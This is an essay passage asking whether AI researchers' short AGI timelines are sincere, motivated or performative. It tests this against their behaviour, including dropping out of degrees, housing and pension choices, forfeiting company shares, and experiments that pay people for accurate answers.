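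Press reports of students leaving university because of AGI have attracted much attention. In 2025, Futurism's *AGI In the Sky* relayed a Forbes interview with Alice Blair, who enrolled at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2023. She said, "I was concerned I might not be alive to graduate because of AGI." She now works as a technical writer at the Center for AI Safety and has no plans to return. Futurism also quotes Jurković, but he had finished his degree.

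*No Fate But What We Make*, a personal blog post that draws on the same Forbes report, calls the departures a "rare dropout wave" at Harvard and MIT. It names only one other student who left, Adam Kaufman, who gave up physics and computer science at Harvard to work on deceptive AI behaviour at Redwood Research, a non-profit. Two named students are very weak evidence of a wave. The post also says half of Harvard's undergraduates consider the risk of extinction from AI as urgent as pandemics or nuclear war. If so, nearly all of the worried students stayed enrolled.

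Blair stated her reason explicitly, and she gave up a prestigious degree. But according to the blog she left in 2024, so she had spent only a year or so on it, and American universities often let students who leave apply to return. Both she and Adam Kaufman went to organisations that work on AI safety, and a student who expected AGI in 2045 might also leave for a job in the field she hoped to join. Futurism also reports that Blair had hoped to meet people interested in making AI safe, apparently at MIT, and was disappointed, which would be another reason to leave.

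Leaving a degree without giving a reason is even weaker evidence. In a short online biography, Kokotajlo says that he left a philosophy doctorate to work at AI Impacts, a research group. He doesn't say that his timeline was the reason, and students leave philosophy doctorates for many other reasons. A particle physicist who answered the same question as the doctor in India was moving into alignment, partly out of altruism and partly to avoid dying along with everyone they knew. That explanation connects the move to a fear of AI, but the new career might be just as long as the old one.

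### Homes

Jurković also thinks buying property makes less sense if AGI is near. But a buyer gets somewhere to live immediately and can sell whenever she likes, so taking out a thirty-year mortgage doesn't necessarily mean she expects thirty more normal years.

Suppose a researcher buys a $500,000 home with a $50,000 deposit and $10,000 in fees, and her mortgage payments and upkeep equal the rent she would otherwise have paid. If she sells a few years later at the same price, and selling costs $30,000, she has lost $40,000 in fees, or 8% of the price. If a catastrophe happens first, she has given up $60,000 that she could have spent on something else. Sceptics expect pessimists to borrow, and a mortgage is a cheap way to do so.

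Paying cash would be much better evidence that she expects a long future. She would spend $510,000 upfront and save $30,000 a year compared with renting, so she would need 17 years to recover the money without selling the house. An outsider who knew only that two researchers had bought similar houses would not know how each had paid.

A researcher who expects AGI to replace wages has reasons both to buy a home and to avoid debt. If she lost her salary, she could lose a mortgaged home, but she would still have somewhere to live if she owned it outright. A parent who commented on Wise's essay wants to leave their children a nest egg because hard work may no longer be a way to get ahead. The parent wondered how society would then decide "who gets the nice beach-house". Buying property for that reason would be a sign that someone believes in AGI, but it would probably look like ordinary prudence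 to neighbours.

### Living apart from a family

The respondent who had put off a second child was also spending two-thirds of his time in San Francisco while his wife and child lived in Boston. He said that if he still had the 30-year timeline he held in 2019, he would probably look to settle in Boston, even if that made him somewhat less productive.

He could easily end this arrangement by flying home and staying there, but he can't get back the months he has already spent away from a young child, whether or not AGI arrives. Because he could stop at any time, the fact that he continues shows that he still thinks the work is worth the separation, whereas someone who signed up for a long degree years ago may be carrying on out of habit.

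People also live apart from their families for money or ambition, and the work might have mattered a great deal to him at any timeline. His own statement about what he would have done otherwise connects the separation to his forecast. He had also opted out of workplace pensions, so his saving, his plans for children and where he spent his time had all changed in the direction his belief would predict. The three changes are not independent evidence, because a couple who spend most of the year apart have a practical reason to postpone a baby. Even so, few people would make all three changes just to support something they had said about AI.

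### Research agendas, leases and grants

Researchers can change what they work on far more easily than where their families live. Another respondent in the same discussion had given lower priority to projects on group rationality and on how to set priorities, because they seemed too slow and too indirectly relevant to AI. A researcher can drop a project like that in a week and lose only the unfinished work.

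A researcher who sincerely expects AGI in five years might still begin a ten-year agenda. She may hope AI systems will complete it faster than she could, or think her work will matter most if her forecast is wrong. Choosing short projects is also weak evidence that a researcher expects AGI soon, because funders and employers may prefer them.

An organisation's office lease can be a weaker commitment than it looks. Rent due after AGI won't deter a director who expects either catastrophe or abundance. Suppose a landlord offers a ten-year lease at $200,000 a year or a three-year lease at $230,000 a year. A director who is sure that money will be worthless in three years saves $90,000 by signing the longer lease. A less certain director can ask for a break clause. If the organisation may leave after five years by paying six months' rent, it has committed itself to at most $1.1 million, rather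 than the full $2 million.

Audited accounts usually list the lease payments an organisation still owes, so outsiders could check these commitments more easily than anyone's pension. They would learn less about any one researcher's beliefs, since a board may have approved the lease and few staff may have had a say. Buying a building outright would reveal more than leasing one, because the organisation would pay now for decades of use.

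Grants are even weaker evidence of a funder's timeline if they end before the predicted date. A funder who expects AGI in five years and promises $500,000 a year for three years will have spent everything before then. That funder may even prefer one three-year grant to three separate ones, because the recipients can do research instead of reapplying every year. An endowment meant to last for decades would be a better test, since the funder would be holding back money that could have paid for work before AGI arrived.

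## Whether behaviour can expose incentive-driven or performative claims

Decisions about pensions, doctorates and endowments can help show whether people act on a forecast. Many critics of short timelines also want to know whether people make such forecasts because it pays. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) that AI safety experts and AI risk researchers "are paid to be doomers".

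He could mean that researchers' short timelines are performative claims made to please their funders, or that they are motivated beliefs, held sincerely after years among people who reward the view with grants and friendship.

### Why private acts rule out only one explanation

Suppose an observer thinks a researcher's short timeline is equally likely to be a belief based on evidence, a motivated belief or a performance. Suppose also that 30% of people with either kind of sincere belief would quietly stop saving for retirement, compared with 10% of performers. If the observer learns that the researcher has quietly stopped saving, the probability of a performance falls from 33% to 14%. The probabilities of the other two explanations rise to 43% each, so they remain equally likely.

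More evidence of the same kind doesn't help distinguish the other two explanations. A second private act, independent of the first and with the same probabilities, would leave the probability of a performance at 5% and the other two at 47% each.

An act is more informative if it makes her give up the income that supposedly produced her belief. Motivated believers should be less willing to do this than people whose belief rests on evidence. Suppose 30% of people with evidence-based beliefs would give up the income, compared with 15% of motivated believers and 5% of performers. Starting again from equal odds, the act raises the probability that her belief rests on evidence to 60%, with motivated belief at 30% and performance at 10%. However, this tests only financial incentives, because a researcher who gives up her shares keeps her friends and may gain standing among them.

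### Whether timelines follow careers

The financial incentives are large enough to tempt people. OpenAI's stock pay averages about $1.5 million per employee, according to Fortune (2026), and those shares are worth more if investors think AGI is near. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that AGI by 2027 was plausible, and later started a hedge fund of the same name. Fortune (2025) put the fund at $1.5 billion and reported that several of his former colleagues think he is repackaging hype as an investment pitch. A fund that size would bring in $30 million a year from an assumed 2% management fee, whether or not AGI arrived. Aschenbrenner has clearly profited from his forecast, but this doesn't show that he made it for the money.

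Andreessen's argument is stronger for non-profits. A company can sell software whatever its staff believe about extinction. But an organisation that exists to prevent an AI catastrophe would struggle to raise money if its staff stopped expecting one, so its researchers have a lot to lose by changing their minds.

Still, a link between jobs and timelines could arise without anyone's pay affecting their beliefs. Imagine 10,000 machine-learning researchers, of whom 5% have short timelines. If safety organisations hire 300 people, all from that 5%, their staff will all have short timelines even though nobody changed their mind to get a job. The agreement among those 300 would be poor evidence that they are right, because the organisations selected for it.

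Some researchers also held the belief before it paid much. Kokotajlo was looking for ways to bet on short timelines in 2020, two years before he joined OpenAI, and Soares stopped contributing to his pension around 2016. This makes money a less likely cause of their views, but approval from a small group of friends could still have influenced them long before any funder did.

Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, answers the charge most directly. In his resignation thread, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* carried in Turkish translation, he denied that the warnings were marketing. He said that many executives and senior researchers choose their words carefully to sound sensible in the press, but admit their fears in private. If so, public statements from AI companies understate what their staff believe.

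Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that Hubinger responded to the thread by calling Coxon correct and saying that Anthropic had no plan yet. An investor might hear a warning that a company's product could kill everyone as a boast about how powerful the product is, but admitting that the company has no plan would be an odd way to promote it.

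Nobody outside these companies can check what Coxon heard in private. He and Andreessen could both be right, because Coxon's reply concerns people whose employers sell AI and Andreessen's charge is most plausible for people whose employers warn about it.

### Kokotajlo's shares

OpenAI used to ask departing employees to promise never to disparage the company, and threatened to cancel the vested shares (those already earned) of anyone who refused. Kokotajlo resigned in 2024 and would not sign. TIME magazine estimated that he stood to lose about $2 million. In comments on a LessWrong post by simeon_c, Kokotajlo guessed that the shares made up at least 85% of his family's net worth. On TIME's estimate, losing them would have left the family with about $350,000.

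After journalists published the terms, OpenAI told former employees that it had not cancelled any vested shares and would not do so. It let Kokotajlo keep his, according to *Her şeyini riske atıp uyardı*, an article in the Turkish newspaper Sözcü. But he had written about the shares as already gone, so he evidently expected to lose them when he refused.

His refusal is good evidence that he was not performing, because hardly anyone was watching and there were easier ways to win applause. The agreement forbade signatories from revealing that it existed, so the public did not know there was anything to refuse. In the same comments he wrote that he was "a bit scared of media attention" and did not know whether the sacrifice had been worth it.

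The refusal is much weaker evidence of when he expected AGI. He wanted to stay free to criticise OpenAI, and he had lost trust in its leaders' ability to handle AGI responsibly. A colleague who distrusted them just as much but expected AGI in 2045 would have had the same reason to refuse, and would have had two decades to use that freedom.

A short timeline doesn't even reliably make the sacrifice smaller. The two researchers in the first section both gave AGI an 80% chance, but the first valued a saved dollar at $1.42 and the second at $0.385. Giving up $2 million would feel like losing $2.84 million to the first, who expects to need savings when her wages disappear, and like losing $770,000 to the second. OpenAI's shares might also soar in the future the first researcher fears, which would make refusing cost her even more.

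Refusing can bring rewards that offset some of its cost. The LessWrong post proposed that AI safety funders give Kokotajlo money or social reward, partly to encourage others to refuse. One commenter argued that signing such an agreement should usually disqualify people from leadership in AI safety, so refusing had kept him eligible. He now leads the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*. He could not have counted on these rewards when he refused. But a researcher who leaves an AI company today knows what happened to him, so the next refusal will be weaker evidence than his was.

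### Coxon's shares

Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that Coxon left Anthropic after four months, when employees need six for their shares to start vesting. His resignation post quickly drew a huge audience, with over 115 million views, including repeat visits, by the time Mills wrote. NDTV's *Anthropic Whistleblower Left Money On The Table To Warn Against AI Threat* contrasts him with earlier critics who, it says, mostly cashed out before they left, but Mills only presumed that those critics' shares had vested.

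Neither report gives the size of his grant. If it was worth $4 million and vested evenly over four years, two more months at work would have earned him the first eighth, or $500,000. He would still have forfeited the other $3.5 million if he had left in November, so leaving earlier would have cost him $500,000.

A short timeline hardly explains why Coxon left without waiting two months for the shares. He wrote that the people building AI think it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Two months was about 4% of the time left until the end of 2030, so someone who shared that fear could have waited without contradicting himself. He may have left at once because the work revolted him. The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* says that he had moved from training models to safety research a week earlier, but still had a "feeling of impending doom". It also reports him saying that the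 money barely affected his decision.

Leaving early also made Coxon more credible. He told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation of Anthropic, which he could not have said if he had left two months later and kept the shares. A calculating campaigner might have given up $500,000 to be able to say that and get the coverage that followed. There is no sign that Coxon planned this, but he acted too publicly for his choice to rule out that motive, as Kokotajlo's does.

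Distrust of his employer seems to have played a smaller part in Coxon's resignation than in Kokotajlo's. Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety, but he feared that competition would force every company to cut corners.

Coxon still owns shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. In November 2026 the Stanford political scientist Rob Reich asked him why he had kept them. "I like money, bro," Coxon answered, and he agreed that it was "blood money", according to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*. He added that he would donate the proceeds if he thought it would change anything. Keeping the shares doesn't contradict his stated view, because he says only that AI *could* kill everyone, and he could still spend the money if it doesn't.

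The shares also give him a financial reason to keep quiet. He has suggested that preventing a global race may require a temporary ban on improving AI models, which would probably lower OpenAI's value. However, one person's campaigning barely changes the chance of a ban, so his expected financial loss from speaking out is small.

Keeping shares isn't always a choice, either. Fortune's *‘I’m just stuck’* (2026) describes a former OpenAI researcher with $700,000 of equity that he considers overvalued and cannot sell. An observer who took his holding as a sign of confidence in OpenAI would conclude the opposite of what he thinks.

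Coxon told Reich he was not sure he had been right to leave. He might have done more good by staying to work on safety, and he has not ruled out going back to an AI company. Hubinger agrees with him about the danger and has stayed. Sincere concern can lead people to resign or to stay, so an observer learns little from that choice alone.

### Beliefs that people profess but only partly hold

People can fail to act on a professed belief without lying about it. In his essay *Belief in Belief* (2007), Yudkowsky retells Carl Sagan's story of a man who claims to have a dragon in his garage. When visitors ask to see it, listen for its breathing, or throw flour into the air to reveal its outline, he says that it is invisible, inaudible, and permeable to flour. Yudkowsky points out that the man always knows in advance which results he will have to explain away, so some part of his mind must accurately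 picture an empty garage. He doesn't expect to find a dragon, but he believes that he ought to believe in one.

The equivalent in AI would be a researcher who says that AGI is three years away but always has a reason why next year will look normal. Asking her what she expects to see soon would help expose this. This question works less well on people who expect a sudden jump.

Kokotajlo's forecasts are specific enough that a miss would be hard to excuse. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that he expects superintelligence in 2027 and puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 above 50%. He will look wrong if nothing happens by the end of 2027, whereas someone who says every year that AGI is "a few years away" never reaches a date when the prediction can be checked.

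The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier thinks many odd beliefs have little effect on what people do. In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) he discusses the rumour that a pizzeria in Washington was the centre of a child abuse ring. One man took the rumour literally, arrived with a rifle and demanded the children's release. Others who said they believed it only left the restaurant a one-star review. Mercier argues that most of them held the belief "reflectively", meaning they accepted it without connecting it to the rest of what they knew or to their plans.

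In *Religion as Make-Believe* (2023), the philosopher Neil Van Leeuwen distinguishes factual beliefs, which guide a person's behaviour everywhere, from religious credences, which guide it mainly in particular settings such as worship. By this test, a timeline that shapes what a researcher says at a safety conference but never affects how she handles her money would resemble a credence. Her career couldn't show which it is, because everyone around her at work takes the belief seriously. This is a better reason to ask about her pension than sceptics usually give, though what the answer shows would still depend on which future she expects.

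Writing about his former colleagues in his thread, Coxon said that many people at OpenAI have not deeply taken in the risks to civilisation. He thought people at Anthropic understand the risks well but believe that someone less responsible will build the technology if they don't. If he is right, staying at an AI company doesn't show how fully someone believes in the risks.

### What happened when researchers paid for accurate answers

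Political scientists have measured how much of a professed belief is for show. Democrats and Republicans in the United States tend to answer factual questions about the economy in ways that flatter their own side. In two experiments, Bullock, Gerber, Hill and Huber asked such questions and paid some participants to answer correctly. Payment shrank the gap between the parties by about 55% on average in one experiment and 60% in the other, according to an early version of the paper quoted in Mother Jones' *Using Cash Rewards to Make Partisans Less Partisan* (2013). The paper appeared in a journal in 2015.

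Caplan was delighted with these results. He wrote in *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (Bet On It) that the effects were so large they surprised even him.

Asking people to be accurate can make their answers more accurate, even without payment. In *You Cannot be Serious*, Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015) ran two nationally representative surveys in which they offered some respondents payment for accuracy and showed others an on-screen appeal to be accurate. Both methods significantly reduced partisan differences in the answers. Prior and his colleagues concluded that many partisans treat a factual question about the economy as a request for their opinion unless something prompts them not to. An AI researcher asked when AGI will arrive could easily do the same, and answer with how seriously she thinks people should take it.

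Economists have found a similar effect on forecasts, which resemble AGI timelines more than factual questions do. Paying Americans for accurate predictions of inflation shrank the partisan gap by about 70%. The remaining gap might reflect motivated belief, since people kept their views even when doing so could cost them money, or it might reflect honest disagreement between people who follow different news.

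Some people who changed their answers in these experiments had no idea what the right answer was. They guessed in their party's favour when no money was at stake and more carefully when it was, so a changed answer doesn't always mean that someone had been hiding what they knew. Such guessing could matter more with AGI timelines, because nobody knows when AGI will arrive and every answer is partly a guess.

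### Testing AI researchers for incentives

Nobody appears to have published an experiment like these on AI safety researchers, but the three explanations predict different results.

| What the investigator changes | Performative claim | Motivated belief | Belief based on evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks anonymously instead of in public | Timeline lengthens | Little change | Little change |
| Pays for accuracy | Timeline lengthens | Lengthens a little, if at all | Little change |
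| Follows people who change job or funder | Changes at once | Drifts over months or years | Changes only with the evidence |

The table is based on the assumption that people have an incentive to state short timelines. Coxon's account implies that senior staff at AI companies have an incentive to state long ones, so they should give shorter timelines when they are anonymous.

For the first test, an investigator could randomly assign half the participants to forecast under their own names and the other half to forecast anonymously. Suppose answers to "What is the chance of AGI by 2030?" typically vary by about 30 percentage points around the average. The investigator would need about 140 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between the groups' averages. As with the survey about children, that is a large share of the field.

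Both groups would need to answer exactly the same question. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers about two similar milestones. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance of full automation of every occupation only by 2116. If a change of wording can move the answer by 69 years, comparing public and private answers to differently worded questions would reveal nothing about honesty.

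Paying for accuracy is harder, because a reward for a correct forecast about 2035 arrives too late to influence anyone who expects AGI in 2030. The investigator could instead pay for accurate forecasts about the coming year. Suppose safety researchers give an average 60% chance that AI will pass some milestone within twelve months, and similar researchers outside the field give 30%. If payment reduces the gap from 30 points to 13, a little over half of the original gap was probably show or careless guessing, about the same share as in the partisan experiments. But someone could forecast carefully about next year and still exaggerate about 2030. Owning AI shares could also distort people's answers, as it distorts their bets.

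Only the third test has much chance of detecting motivated belief, because it changes the reward that supposedly sustains the belief. It needs a comparison group, since news about AI changes everyone's timelines. If people who join an AI company shorten their median date by three years while similar people who don't join shorten theirs by two, the new job accounts for at most one year. Even that year could come from selection, because people who have just become more alarmed may be more likely to change jobs, or from new evidence, because the company may show new staff models that the public hasn't seen.

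A funder's sudden collapse avoids some of these problems, because the researchers don't choose it. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX failed in November 2022, the Future Fund, which had financed AI safety work, collapsed too. An investigator could compare how its grantees' stated timelines changed after the collapse with how other researchers' timelines changed over the same months. However, many grantees would have applied to funders with similar views, so losing the Future Fund's support may not have changed their incentives much.

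The only evidence so far is individual histories. Kokotajlo had short timelines before he joined OpenAI, while he worked there and after he left, so his salary doesn't seem to have driven them. In November 2025, seven months after *AI 2027* made him famous, he said that his median had moved to the 2030s. The admission was awkward for the lead author of a scenario with that title. He has since moved his dates earlier again. One would expect someone who responds to evidence to revise in both directions, but a single well-known forecaster can't show what is typical.

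### Incentives to give long timelines

People who say that AGI is far away have incentives too. Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies, and he opposes regulation that could reduce their profits. He could lose a lot of money if legislators came to expect dangerous AI by 2029. A professor who has spent thirty years on a rival approach to AI has a reputation to protect.

Ege Erdil, Kokotajlo's opponent in the discussion that Patel hosted, has a median date of 2040 for the automation of all work. He co-founded Mechanize, which aims to bring about that automation. The company gives him an incentive to say that automation is near, because investors will then pay more, but also to play down the risk of imminent catastrophe, which would be a reason to shut the company down. He also gives about a 20% chance to an intelligence explosion before 2029 that would produce AI more competent than any human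 expert, which is high enough that Bloom's question about pensions would apply to him too.

An investigator should therefore make the same offers to both sides. Suppose that, without payment, safety researchers put the chance of some AI milestone at 60% and sceptics put it at 10%, and that payment moves the two groups to 50% and 25%. The gap narrows by 25 points, and the sceptics account for 15 of them. An investigator who paid only the safety researchers would find that they had exaggerated by 10 points, but would not learn that the sceptics' unpaid answer was further from their own best guess.
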